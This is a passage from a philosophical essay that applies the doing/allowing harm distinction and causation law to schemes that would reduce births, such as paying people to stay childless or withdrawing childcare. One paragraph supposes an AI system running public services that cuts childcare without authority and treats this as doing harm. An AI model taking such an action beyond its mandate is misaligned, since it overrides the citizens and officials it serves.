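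Woollard could answer that a lack of blood goes against our normal presuppositions, like a lack of oxygen. A society in which hardly anybody has children goes against them now, so at first a complete chain would lead from the payment to extinction. But Blair doubts that expectations can determine whether an absence counts as substantial. In a long war, bombs that use up the oxygen in the air may become so common that nobody is surprised by them, and a soldier who suffocates people with one has still killed them. The payment raises the same worry over a longer period. By 2400 everyone alive would have grown up with it, and an empty school would surprise nobody. If the absence of children then stopped counting as substantial, the company would have gone from ending humanity to merely letting it end, by continuing the payment for long enough.

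Woollard has also suggested to Blair that an agent merely allows harm when the harm would not have depended on the agent if the crucial absence had come about in some other way. This would explain why removing a rock that doesn't belong to the driver counts as allowing. It would also seem to make the payment a case of allowing, because extinction would not have depended on the company if people had lost interest in parenthood for other reasons. But as Blair says, a stabbing has the same structure, since the death would not have depended on the knife if the victim's blood had stopped flowing for some other reason. So it is better to conclude that the company can bring about an absence, and to treat the lack of an injured owner as a separate point about how strong anyone's complaint can be.

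### If births were falling anyway

A shaper might admit all this and reply that births were already declining, which may well be true given the United Nations' projection for 2100. But this reply can mean two different things, and only one is a good defence.

The absent-agent test says that an agent merely allows a harm if it would have happened without them, but that may be because somebody else would have done the same. Howard-Snyder imagined an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way and at the same time. By this test Franz only allowed the death, which is absurd. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's availability does not make Franz's act any less wrong. Woollard concludes more generally that someone can do harm without making a difference to whether it happens. Even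 if a rival was ready to launch the same scheme, the company has still brought about the childlessness of the people who took its money.

Alternatively, the shaper may mean that its act had no effect. Perhaps everyone who accepted the payment would have stayed childless anyway. Then nobody is childless because of the offer, and the company is like Franz if he had arrived at the cell to find the prisoner already dead. It has not ended humanity or hastened its end. At most, like the bystander, it might have helped and did not.

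These two defences call for different evidence. A rival's plans are irrelevant, but it would matter a good deal if the company had first opened the offer in half of a country's districts and births had fallen just as fast in the other half. If births had fallen faster where the offer was open, the company would be responsible for the difference.

Such a difference could be very large even in a population already on its way out. If each generation is *r* times the size of the one before, and the present generation has *N* members, the number of people in all later generations together is

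N × r / (1 − r)

Suppose that *N* is ten billion. At the United Nations' projected fertility for 2100, *r* is about 0.88, and about 73 billion more people will live before humanity dies out. If the payment lowers births to one per woman, *r* falls to about 0.5 and the total to ten billion. The company would have prevented some 63 billion births, brought extinction forward by about four thousand years, and removed most of the time in which the decline might have reversed. The projected fertility would have to hold for 170 generations to end humanity, so it does not prove that humanity was already doomed.

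How we describe the outcome matters here, as it did in Bennett's reply about Victor. If the outcome is that humanity dies out *eventually*, and it was going to anyway, then nearly everything the company could have done would have led to it, and the company's relevance is negative. If the outcome is that humanity dies out by the year 3100, the company's relevance is positive. The more precise description seems right, because we don't excuse murderers on the grounds that their victims would have died eventually.

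### Judging the act before classifying it

Many of these arguments rest on what seems obvious about a case, and disapproval of an act can affect whether people call it doing. Evidence for this includes two experiments in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008). Knobe's *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist* describes the design of one. The experimenters randomly assigned people to read one of two stories about an emergency doctor called Bennett, whose unconscious, homeless patient is on a respirator, will never wake up and has at most two weeks to live. In one story the doctor thinks that the man deserves to die with dignity. In the other he thinks that "this bum" is soaking up his time and resources. In both he disconnects the respirator, wanting the man to die, and the man dies.

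The experimenters then asked whether the doctor had ended the man's life or allowed it to end. Readers of the dignity version tended to say that he allowed it to end, while readers of the contemptuous version tended to say that he ended it. Even among readers of the dignity version, those who thought euthanasia was wrong were less likely to say that he allowed the death. Cushman and colleagues also found that opponents of abortion were more likely than supporters of abortion rights to see seeking an abortion as a cause of what happened afterwards. Similar disagreements seem likely over any scheme that pays people to stay childless.

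Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues extended this work in *How do people use 'killing', 'letting die' and related bioethical concepts?* (2020), a study of 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople. The main result, according to extracts on the blog Ethical Psychology (2022), was that people tended to say doctors who followed a patient's wishes allowed the patient's life to end, whether they withheld treatment or gave a lethal injection. A lethal injection is about as clear a case of doing as there is, so consent seems to strongly influence the words people choose. People could easily describe the payment as allowing harm for the same reason, because everyone who takes it has agreed to the terms.

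The experiments' implications for the doctrine are less clear. If disapproval merely biases people, we can try to correct for it. Knobe thinks instead that moral considerations are part of how we ordinarily understand action and causation. That would be a bigger problem for the doctrine, because "doing harm is harder to justify" might then be partly true by definition. Cushman and colleagues didn't regard their results as a special threat, since moral judgment seems to affect many other concepts. There is also some evidence that judgments about whether an act is wrong and whether it is a killing can depend on different factors. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that an agent's intentions affected whether people thought an act wrong, while the order in which its good and bad effects occurred affected whether they called it a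 killing.

Readers can check their first reaction to the payment by changing only the company's motive. In one version the company despises humanity, and in another it hopes to relieve pressure on land and energy. A reader who calls the first doing and the second allowing is probably responding to the motive, since each of the five tests gives the same result for the launch of the offer in both versions.

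## Withdrawing the support people need to have children

A provider that withdraws support acts, but its act is to stop helping. We could describe this as taking away something that was keeping births up, or as declining to keep paying for other people's children. Most examples of doing and allowing harm involve pushing someone or failing to rescue them, and it isn't obvious which of these withdrawing support resembles more.

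McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* focuses on cases in which someone removes life-saving aid or protection. The case of the enemy who pulls away the firefighter's net comes from this article. In a companion case, the firefighter moves the net himself because more people are about to jump from another building. McMahan thinks the enemy kills the person who hits the ground, while the firefighter only lets that person die.

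The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes his case of the impoverished village. You have given your accountant full power of attorney, and because of a misunderstanding he is about to sign away 10% of your income to save the lives of people in a remote village. You call and tell him not to. The villagers would have lived if you had not called, but few people would say that you killed them.

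### Four ways to classify a removed barrier

Quinn and Bennett count every removal of a barrier as doing harm, because the harm comes about through something the agent does. On their accounts, the donor kills by making the phone call. Quinn said his account might need special amendments for some withdrawals of aid but, as *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* points out, he never explained what they were.

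Foot, as most people read her, and Samuel Rickless count every removal as allowing harm. The enemy is a difficult case for them. Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement, and that a passer-by who moved the net to catch five other people would only be letting the first person die. But we might be lenient towards the passer-by because he saves more people than he loses. Woollard offers a cleaner comparison, in which a man moves a net to save his wife from a nearby fire. In one version the net is his own, and in the other it belongs to the person about to fall. His motive is the same in both, but he seems to do harm only when he takes the other person's net. If that's right, malice can't fully explain our judgement of the enemy.

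McMahan and Woollard hold that removing support sometimes counts as doing harm and sometimes as allowing it. Matthew Hanser, Timothy Hall, and Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put such removals in a third category, though they disagree about how much this category matters morally. Hanser thinks that preventing someone from being saved is no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, but that it is worse if the agent uses up or removes resources that belong to somebody else. Hall (2008), in *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, argues that denying people resources is morally distinct whether or not we also call it doing or allowing harm. Part of his argument is that political societies can distribute resources. This suits childcare well, since who should get a nursery place is a normal political question.

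Barry and Øverland place enabling harm between doing and allowing it. On their view, people must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but less than to avoid doing it. In *Are trade subsidies and tariffs killing the global poor?*, they apply this to economic policy. They imagine a rich country that subsidises its farmers, so that farmers in a poor country lose their market and some people there die of poverty. They conclude that the rich country enables these deaths. It has done something, but no complete causal process leads from the subsidy to the deaths, because people die when trade that would have kept them alive doesn't take place.

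To show that this matters, they suppose that a subsidy would cut deaths from poverty in one poor country from 10,000 to zero, while raising them in another from 1,000 to 2,000. They find it plausible that we should pay the subsidy, although very few people think we may kill 1,000 people to save 10,000. By the same reasoning, a government could more easily justify closing nurseries to pay for hospitals than releasing the sterilant. But on a further-loss view, hardly any benefit would outweigh the end of humanity, so this difference might not matter in practice.

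### Experiments on the third category

Barry and colleagues tested whether people without philosophical training recognise enabling as a separate category. They ran three experiments, each with a different group of 240 people in the United States recruited through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one story in which a cart rolls downhill and injures Tom. John either pushes the cart, fails to put a rock in its way, puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping, or removes a rock that would have stopped the cart. Each story had a "knowing" version, in which John knows that Tom will be hurt and could easily avoid it, and an "innocent" version, in which he couldn't be expected to know. In each experiment, thirty people read each of the eight versions.

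In the first experiment, people could only choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". In the second, they could also choose "enabling harm". In the third, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

| What John does | "Doing", two options | "Doing", three options | "Allowing", three options | "Enabling", three options | Should compensate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
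| Pushes cart, knowing | 83% | 80% | 7% | 13% | 6.2 |
| Pushes cart, innocent | 57% | 33% | 13% | 53% | 4.9 |
| Doesn't place rock, knowing | 10% | 3% | 77% | 20% | 4.3 |
| Doesn't place rock, innocent | 7% | 3% | 80% | 17% | 2.6 |
| Blocks escape, knowing | 60% | 33% | 13% | 53% | 6.0 |
| Blocks escape, innocent | 40% | 7% | 17% | 77% | 2.6 |
| Removes rock, knowing | 63% | 33% | 30% | 37% | 5.9 |
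| Removes rock, innocent | 20% | 13% | 23% | 63% | 2.5 |

Barry and colleagues conclude that philosophers should replace the two-way distinction with a three-way one. The figures support this well for blocking Tom's escape, but less well for removing the rock, the story most like the withdrawal. When John knows what will happen, eleven of the thirty answers were "enabling", ten were "doing" and nine were "allowing". Across both versions, people chose "enabling" more often for removing the rock than for pushing the cart, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

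Another difficulty is that more than half of the people who read about the innocent push called it enabling, although philosophers generally agree that pushing the cart is doing harm. Some of these readers may have used "enabling" as a milder word for an accident, without a distinct causal structure in mind.

People thought John owed about as much compensation for removing the rock as for pushing the cart if he knew what would happen, but no more than for failing to put a rock down if he didn't. The ratings therefore don't put enabling halfway between doing and allowing. They suggest that people would judge a provider very differently depending on whether it expected births to collapse. They don't show whether those judgments would be right, and the stories leave out who owned the rock.

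### McMahan's three questions

On McMahan's account, removing protection counts as letting someone die only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either still needs support from that person or hasn't begun to work. The firefighter lets someone die because his net hasn't caught anyone yet, and the donor does so because the money hasn't left the account. A doctor who unplugs one patient's respirator to save five others also lets that patient die, since the respirator was working but keeping it going used the doctor's resources. The enemy kills because he didn't provide the protection he removes.

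Support could be withdrawn in several ways, which McMahan's questions distinguish quite sharply. Suppose a firm has been paying for nursery places and fertility treatment across a country, and it stops. The firm allows births to fall, because it provided the support itself and had to keep paying every month for it to continue. Now suppose instead that the firm had given an independent trust enough money to run the nurseries indefinitely, and the firm's lawyers later found a way to get the money back. Closing the nurseries in this way would count as doing harm, because they no longer needed anything from the firm.

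Suppose that an AI system runs a country's public services and cuts childcare that citizens pay for. The system administers the nurseries but didn't provide them, so its position is like that of the accountant in the village case. The donor can cancel the gift, but an accountant who cancels it against the donor's wishes isn't withholding anything of his own. If the AI system makes the cut without authority, it is doing harm on McMahan's account, even if its only aim is to meet a budget target.

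McMahan also accepts that one agent can act on behalf of another, as when a doctor disconnects the aid someone is providing, at the provider's request. So if parliament votes for the cut and the AI system carries it out, the citizens are withdrawing their own support. The case is harder if citizens told the system to spend their money well and never thought about nurseries. The answer then depends on how much they had delegated, which McMahan's questions don't settle.

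An outsider who disables fertility clinics does harm on this account, whatever the answers to the other two questions, because the outsider didn't provide the clinics. One attack wouldn't end humanity, since people could repair the clinics or build new ones. The outsider would have to keep attacking them for generations or destroy the knowledge needed to run them.

### Whose support it is

Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, puts more weight on who owns the barrier. Suppose Victor is trapped on a slope below a rolling boulder, and a parked car will stop the boulder. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder crushes Victor. Woollard says that Bob does harm if the car is Victor's, but merely allows harm if the car is Bob's own. She still thinks that allowing harm by an action is morally different from allowing it by doing nothing. If a snake has bitten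 Bob and he must drive to hospital at once to survive, she thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's.

She also doubts that we should look for transfers or releases of energy, as Barry and Øverland do, to decide whether an unbroken sequence connects an act to a harm. Making an online bank payment or passing a law can be part of such a sequence. This matters for withdrawing support, because a government can close thousands of nurseries by passing a budget.

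The firm ending its own subsidy is like Bob driving away his own car, while the outsider is like Bob taking Victor's. Whether withdrawing public childcare counts as doing or allowing harm depends on what claim parents have to it. Woollard is interested in claims that don't rest on need, such as ownership, and she recommends asking about them when assessing trade agreements between rich and poor countries. Parents who have paid contributions in return for a guaranteed nursery place seem to have such a claim. Parents who only get whatever each year's budget offers have a weaker one, however badly they need the place.

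These claims belong to people who want children now, and withdrawing support harms many of them by leaving them without children they wanted. But a claim to a nursery place isn't a claim to the survival of humanity. If parents could show that the government had taken what was theirs, they would have a complaint about their own loss, but this wouldn't settle whether the government had brought about extinction.

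*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects to using ownership to distinguish killing from letting die. McMahan says that aid isn't self-sustaining if it uses resources that "properly belong" to the provider. According to the essay, this means resources that the provider may rightfully use, so McMahan may be classifying some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible. If so, we can't explain why they are permissible by saying that they are cases of letting die.

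McMahan's test isn't morally neutral, so people who disagree about who owns tax revenue could disagree about whether a government had ended humanity or let it end. But owning something doesn't always make it permissible to take it away. Woollard imagines a man who pulls his net from under a falling person because a fire might damage its expensive frame. Many people would call this murder, even though he owns the net. Similarly, a firm that has been funding nurseries with its own money may still act wrongly if it stops without warning.

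The essay's test, which resembles Donagan's, is whether the outcome would have followed if you had made no decision. The essay applies it to Tony Bland, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. The British Law Lords allowed doctors to remove his feeding tube. On this test, removing the tube caused his death, but failing to replace an empty bag of food would have let him die. Similarly, cancelling a standing subsidy would cause births to fall, while failing to renew a yearly one would let them fall.

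As with the payment's automatic fund, this procedural detail seems to matter little morally. The essay agrees, calling it absurd to suppose that we can never withdraw aid that we were free not to give. That is a strong point in the firm's favour. A rival that never paid for nursery places has done less for parents, and it would be odd if the firm's past generosity made it the one that ended humanity. But this defence assumes that people are no worse off after the subsidy ends than if it had never existed.

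### Was there already something to hold back?

Withdrawing the nurseries counts as enabling harm only if they were holding back some harmful process. Ageing and death can't be that process, because if they were, even the sterilant would only remove an obstacle to them.

A better answer is that other pressures would have kept births low without the support. Rents may be high, working hours may be long, and couples may start trying for children at an age when many need medical help. If the provider isn't responsible for these pressures, ending the support is much like moving a net. The pressures needn't already exist when the support ends, just as Quinn's elderly neighbour wasn't in danger before the man rushed off without lighting the furnace.

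The support may also have created some of the need for it. Suppose a man stands on a gallows with a noose around his neck, and an executioner pulls a lever that opens the trapdoor. The trapdoor was holding the man up, so pulling the lever removes a barrier. Rickless usually counts removing a barrier as allowing harm, but he makes an exception here because nothing threatened the man until the trapdoor opened. The case is also a problem for McMahan. If the executioner owns the trapdoor, holding the man up requires continued use of the executioner's property, and McMahan's questions seem to imply that pulling the lever merely lets him die.

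*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* gives a medical example that is closer to what might happen with childcare. A machine gives a dying patient a drug that may prolong life, and the patient's body adapts to the drug. If somebody switches the machine off, the patient dies of shock from losing the drug, not from the original disease. The essay counts this as causing death because the withdrawal creates a new cause of death.

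A society can adapt to nurseries in a similar way. Grandparents who used to look after children take jobs, and rents rise to what couples with two salaries can afford. Suppose women had an average of 1.84 children before the nurseries opened, slightly more than two while they were open, and one after they closed. If society's adaptation to the nurseries explains the whole difference between 1.84 and one, the provider has allowed the old, slow decline to resume but has brought about the much faster decline. This could be true even if the provider owned every nursery and had paid for them all.

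In practice, the old birth rate would be a poor guide, because rents might have risen anyway. We would need to know how many children people would be having now if the nurseries had never opened. Similar regions that never had nurseries would provide some evidence.

People also make plans around support they expect to continue. Lippert-Rasmussen (2015), in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it, partly because people may reasonably rely on an obstacle to harm staying in place. A woman might put off having children until she is 38 because her country guarantees fertility treatment until 42. If the guarantee ends when she is 37, she loses a chance at treatment that she would have taken earlier had she known. Fifteen years' notice would avoid most such losses. But only people who planned around the support can complain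 that it ended too suddenly. Someone born a century later never relied on it, so we can't explain what would be wrong with the long decline that followed by pointing to broken expectations.

### Contraception, schooling and paid work

Births also tend to fall when women get contraception, stay longer in school and find paid work. Hardly anyone thinks a government that opens girls' schools is attacking humanity, but it is hard to explain why not by looking only at causes. Opening a school is an action, and if births fell as a result and stayed low until nobody was left, it would probably count as doing harm under Bennett's and Quinn's tests, as the payment does.

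Withdrawing support differs from providing contraception mainly because it takes away help that people were using to have children they wanted, while contraception helps people have only the children they want. Suppose one woman wants two children and has two with contraception, but would have five without it. Another woman also wants two, but has only one because the government has withdrawn the nursery place she needed. Contraception has prevented three births and the withdrawal only one, but only the second woman has fewer children than she wanted. The size of a fall in births is therefore a poor guide to whether anybody has done something wrong.

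Woollard's question about ownership supports the same conclusion. If births had stayed high only because women couldn't prevent pregnancies, then humanity was relying on something that belonged to those women, as Victor relies on Bob's car. Women who use contraception are withdrawing what is theirs, as Bob does if he drives his car away. A government that supplies contraception is giving them back control of it, and nobody else had a claim to keep it in place. Even on a further-loss view, it doesn't follow that anyone was entitled to prevent that loss by keeping women from controlling their own fertility.

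A shaper could try to use this argument to defend the withdrawal, since closing nurseries lets the government cut taxes, and lower taxes also widen people's options. But the tax saved by one family is unlikely to pay for a full-time nursery place, so the cut doesn't give most parents a way to have the children they had planned. We have to ask whose options have grown and whether those options include having children as well as avoiding them.

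Schooling and paid work are less straightforward than contraception because they can change how many children people want. A woman who might have wanted four children at eighteen may want one after ten years in a job she enjoys. If she could still have four and prefers not to, she has gained an option and lost none. But if her employer dismisses women who become pregnant, the job gives her one option by taking away another. A government that encouraged women into such jobs while closing nurseries couldn't defend the whole fall in births as the result of greater freedom. Surveys that ask people how many children they want, how many they have and what stopped them having more would help show how much of the fall came from people wanting fewer children and how much from obstacles to having them.

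## Whether other people's free choices clear the shaper

Suppose surveys showed that births had fallen mainly because people wanted fewer children. A shaper could then defend itself more simply by saying that it forced nobody. The company behind the payment made an offer, adults who understood it decided how to live, and humanity ended because of their decisions. Pressure or deception could undermine this defence, so assume for now that the company used neither.

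English criminal law has a similar principle. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the standard statement of it in *Causation in the Law*, and the Court of Appeal reproduced their statement in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026). On their account, a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility for what follows, provided the second person intends to exploit the situation the first created and is not acting in concert with the first. If a shopkeeper sells a man a kitchen knife and the man stabs his brother to death, the sale made the stabbing possible, but the law treats only the customer as having caused the death.

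### A man who injected himself

The leading modern case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, decided in 2007 by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. According to the Court of Appeal's summary in *Burgess, R. v* (2008), Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin for a man who had asked for it and gave him a syringe ready for use. The man injected himself and died from the dose. Lower courts held Kennedy guilty of manslaughter. The Lords had to decide when someone who supplies a drug in this way is guilty of manslaughter, and they answered: "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never."

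They also disapproved of the earlier conviction of a man who had held his belt round a friend's arm as a tourniquet while the friend injected himself. A supplier could still be guilty if the two people really administered the drug together. But if tightening the belt doesn't make someone a cause of the death, offering people money to stay childless probably doesn't make a company the cause of their childlessness, at least in law.

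This principle doesn't usually clear helpers of all liability. A shopkeeper who knowingly supplies a knife for a murder may be guilty as an accomplice, even though the customer caused the death. But the man who injected himself committed no crime by doing so, and the Lords pointed out that Kennedy therefore couldn't be an accomplice to one. Staying childless isn't a crime either, so the company would be protected in the same way.

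The choice in *Kennedy* mainly affected the chooser. The man risked his own life, and prosecutors wanted to hold Kennedy responsible for the man's death. People who take the payment also decide something about their own lives, and if one of them later regrets it, the company could reasonably give Kennedy's answer. But the people who take the payment can't accept the end of humanity on behalf of neighbours who refused it, or of old people centuries later who will have nobody to look after them. Someone could agree with the Lords about the injection and still doubt that their reasoning covers these effects on others.

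English courts have since had to decide whether a hidden motive makes a choice uninformed. Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, died in 2015 after drinking whisky and taking a sedative, and a jury convicted Benjamin Field of murdering him. The trial judge had told the jury that Field could have caused the death by giving Farquhar the whisky if Farquhar didn't know that Field meant it to kill him. The Court of Appeal at first upheld the conviction, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him. In 2026 the same court, with different judges, rejected the comparison and quashed the conviction. The swimmer relies on the promise when he decides to swim, but there was no evidence that Farquhar decided to drink because of anything he thought Field would do if Farquhar got into difficulty.

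The prosecution appealed, and in December 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, the judges held that *Kennedy* was still good law, and that a decision to drink isn't legally uninformed merely because the supplier secretly intends the drink to be fatal. By the same reasoning, people who accept the payment are informed if they know what they will get and must give up, even if the company secretly wants humanity gone. The case would differ if the company had promised to care for them in old age without intending to. They might have stayed childless because of that promise, just as the swimmer entered the water because of his friend's promise.

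### Why people accept the principle, and why others don't

One source of the principle, according to Du Bois-Pedain (2021) in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, is the idea that an act can have only one author. If the customer's own will governs the stabbing, the stabbing can't also be the shopkeeper's doing. Sanford Kadish, a leading theorist of criminal law, similarly held that nobody can be said to cause another person's voluntary action. The lawyer Glanville Williams contrasted persuading someone with putting a kettle on a stove. If I urge you to do something and tell you that it will pay, I may make you much more likely to do it, but I don't cause you to do it as the stove causes the water to boil.

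The principle also rests on respect for people's right to run their own lives. The Lords said in *Kennedy* that the law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as able to make their own decisions. If the company were responsible for every decision its offer prompted, the people who took the money would begin to look like its instruments. The principle also protects the freedom of whoever acts first, since a shopkeeper could hardly sell knives if he were responsible for everything customers did with them.

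The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended a moral version. He imagined terrorists who threaten to destroy a city unless a man tortures his mother to death. Gewirth held that if the man refuses and the terrorists carry out their threat, he isn't responsible for the deaths, because the terrorists' own informed and intentional act comes between his refusal and the deaths. This verdict is attractive, but it may depend on the man having only refused to do something terrible, whereas the company did more than refuse a demand.

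The view about action has attracted the most criticism. Hart and Honoré assumed that a free agent starts a new chain of causes, and Michael Moore attacked the metaphysics behind this. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, regards such criticisms as sufficient and looks for a different explanation. Kadish called the principle part of "an ingrained view of the world" and admitted that its origin was a bit mysterious. Bazargan-Forward describes it with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's phrase "an intuition in search of a foundation". Williams conceded that we can study human behaviour as the effect of causes. He meant the principle as a rule for assigning responsibility, which leaves open whether it is a good rule.

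Courts don't apply it consistently either. In *R v Blaue*, a stabbing victim refused a life-saving blood transfusion for religious reasons. Her refusal was free and deliberate, yet the court held that her attacker had caused her death. Du Bois-Pedain also finds it odd that the law's model of a free choice is an addict injecting heroin. If the legal standard is that low, a choice can meet it and still leave a serious moral question about whoever prompted the choice.

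Du Bois-Pedain prefers an approach from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who thought that the more we could have expected a choice, the less it breaks the causal connection. Feinberg also asked how strong a push the person making the choice needed. Du Bois-Pedain applies this to *R v Wallace*, in which a woman poured acid over a former lover as he slept. After months of treatment, when doctors could offer no hope of improvement, he requested and received euthanasia in Belgium. A later jury didn't convict the woman of murder. Du Bois-Pedain argues that she did cause his death, because it took an extraordinary injury to make such a resilient man want to die.

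On Feinberg's approach, the company's responsibility varies from person to person. Someone who never much wanted children needs only a small push, and her own preferences explain most of her choice. The offer explains far more of the choice if she had longed for three children and decided against having them for the money. Du Bois-Pedain adds that a small push doesn't excuse anyone who deliberately exploits another person's known inclinations. If the company found out who was wavering and aimed its advertising at them, it couldn't defend itself by pointing to how easily they agreed.

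### Blomberg's informer and lone killer

Blomberg (2023) goes further, arguing in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* that someone else's free choice need not reduce the first person's blame at all. The paper compares two cases that both end in the death of a man named Mouzone. In "Lone Killer", Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots at him, knowing that there is a 0.8 probability that Mouzone will die. In "Testimony", Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered someone whom Omar loved, while Omar thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, knowing that there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely acts on it.

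Blomberg's argument starts from the claim that people directly control very little. The lone killer directly controls his decision and the movement of his finger, but not whether the bullet hits, since a passing bird could stop it. Blomberg calls responsibility for what we directly control "basic". A person has it if they act freely, know what they are doing, understand its moral significance and can feel emotions such as guilt and indignation. Their motives must also be their own, not the product of manipulation that bypassed their reasoning.

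Responsibility for anything beyond this is "non-basic", and Blomberg thinks it spreads from acts to their results. Someone who is responsible for an act is also responsible for an outcome if the act causes it in roughly the way they intended and foresaw. Blame spreads in the same way when the act is blameworthy at least partly because the person intended and foresaw that outcome.

Stringer meets these conditions in both cases. When he talks to Omar, he moves his lips and tongue instead of his finger, but he still acts freely, with the same aim and the same chance of success, and Mouzone dies in the way he planned. Blomberg concludes that Stringer can be fully to blame for the killing either way. In "Testimony", Omar is fully to blame too. It may be wrong to say that Stringer *killed* Mouzone in that case, if the word implies that nobody else's decision came in between. That wouldn't affect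 Blomberg's claim, which is that people can be responsible for a killing that somebody else carried out.

He uses another example to answer the view that nobody can cause a free choice. Suppose Stringer has poisoned Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. Omar can decide whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if he withholds the antidote, the poison is still a cause of death. Likewise, Omar can decide whether Stringer's information leads to a killing, but if it does, the information is still a cause of that killing.

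Blomberg also considers a case in which Stringer lies and frames an innocent Mouzone for the murder. Most people would blame Stringer for the killing, although his aim and his ability to predict Omar's reaction could be the same as when he tells the truth. This comparison is less decisive than the symmetry between the informer and the lone killer, because a defender of Hart and Honoré can answer that their principle requires an informed decision and the lie prevents Omar from making one. But the defender would still have to explain why it matters so much to *Stringer's* blame that Omar was well informed, when Stringer expected and wanted the same result.

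A director who signs off on the payment because they want humanity gone is in much the same position as Stringer. Signing is the basic act, and the director intends and foresees how people will respond to the offer. The argument fits less well if the company only wants to relieve pressure on land and energy, because Blomberg's principle requires both intention and foresight. He does think, though, that someone who recklessly or negligently leads another person to do wrong can be responsible and partly to blame. He adapted his principle from one by the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, which requires only foresight. On Sartorio's version, a company that expects its offer to end humanity would be responsible for that outcome even if it didn't want it.

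### When a harm passes through somebody else

Bazargan-Forward's account covers people who intend no harm. On this account, a harm passes through another person's agency if it meets three conditions:

1. The first person's act significantly raises the probability that a second person will voluntarily do something that causes the harm.
2. If the first person had not acted, the second would not have done it and the harm would not have occurred.
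3. The first person knows both of these things, or is in a position to know them.

For example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The worker didn't want this to happen but could have known it might. Bazargan-Forward thinks this gives us some reason to hold the worker responsible, without making the vandal any less responsible.

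People may blame the worker less than the vandal because the worker created a smaller risk. If leaving the keys raises the chance of a theft by 50 percentage points, and a theft raises the chance of damage by 50 points, the worker has added only 25 points to the chance of damage. But Bazargan-Forward points out that the first person can create the larger risk. Suppose an act has a 95% chance of prompting one person to do something that is 95% likely to cause harm, and a 5% chance of prompting someone else to do something that is 5% likely to cause harm. Whoever performs the first act takes a risk of just over 90%, even if the second person is the one who responds and takes a risk of only 5%.

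Like the officer who orders the army across Sidgwick's bridge, the company is further from the harm than the people who accept its payment, but it creates far more risk than any of them. If people further from a harm usually deserve less blame because they create less risk, that gives us no reason to be lenient towards the company.

Bazargan-Forward's main argument is that the vandal also wrongs the worker. By taking the bulldozer, the vandal turns the worker's carelessness into a contribution to a crime, which leaves the worker liable to pay for the damage. On this view, we have a claim against others using our actions for wrongful ends that we reject, when that would make us liable.

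Something similar could happen to the first people who accept the payment. One of them might be fond of humanity and assume that the scheme will end in ten years, too soon for her childlessness to have a lasting effect. If the company then renews the offer for centuries, it makes her decision part of how humanity ended, and she would have good reason to resent this. But her complaint is weaker than the worker's, because she wasn't careless and it is hard to see what she could be liable for.

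### When nobody in the middle does wrong

Omar commits murder, and the vandal steals a bulldozer. Similarly, in the version of Hart and Honoré's principle that Bazargan-Forward quotes, the second person intends the harm that occurs or recklessly risks it. Someone who accepts the payment normally does neither. She wants the income, and one child more or less will hardly affect whether humanity survives. She exploits the situation that the company created, so she may fit the looser wording that the Lords quoted in *Kennedy*. But it would be strange to say that she replaces the company as the one responsible for human extinction, when she isn't responsible for it at all.

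A few people might accept the money because they want humanity to end, but one person's childlessness is not a realistic way to end it. These people would resemble a nephew whom Du Bois-Pedain discusses, who suggests a cruise to his rich uncle in the hope that the ship will sink. The ship does sink, but we can't seriously regard the suggestion as a way of killing anyone.

The innocence of the people who accept the payment doesn't by itself make the company responsible. Blomberg rejects what he calls the "pie model", on which each wrong carries a fixed amount of blame that the people responsible must share. If Omar's guilt takes nothing away from Stringer's, then the innocence of the people who accept the payment adds nothing to the company's guilt. Some bad outcomes are also nobody's fault. For example, a language can die out because parents bring up their children in a more widely spoken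 one, without anyone having done wrong.

The opposite argument also fails. It says that if everybody who stayed childless was entitled to do so, there is no wrong for the company to be responsible for. Suppose a town has forty doctors, all of whom may retire whenever they like. A property developer who wants the town to empty privately offers each doctor a generous pension to stop work on the same Friday. Each assumes the others will carry on. They all accept, and several patients die over the weekend. None of the doctors did wrong, but the developer clearly has to answer for the deaths. If the doctors had known about each other's offers, some might have been partly to blame, but that wouldn't have made the developer any less to blame.

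This example is easy because it involves patients. If the developer had instead paid forty members of a chess club to give up chess, the club would have closed and nobody would have had a serious complaint. The choices are equally free in both cases, so the difference must be whether they result in a serious loss. On an equivalence view, the company's payment is like paying the chess players, so long as the last generations are comfortable and well cared for. On a further-loss view, the company has knowingly brought about an immense loss, and it is responsible even if the people who took its money did nothing wrong.

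The freedom of their choices still counts in the company's favour, because people who accept the payment get what they prefer. The covert agent who spread the sterilant has no such defence. But the company would be using this to *justify* what it did, not to deny responsibility for the result, so the benefit has to be large enough to make up for whatever was lost.

### A million free choices

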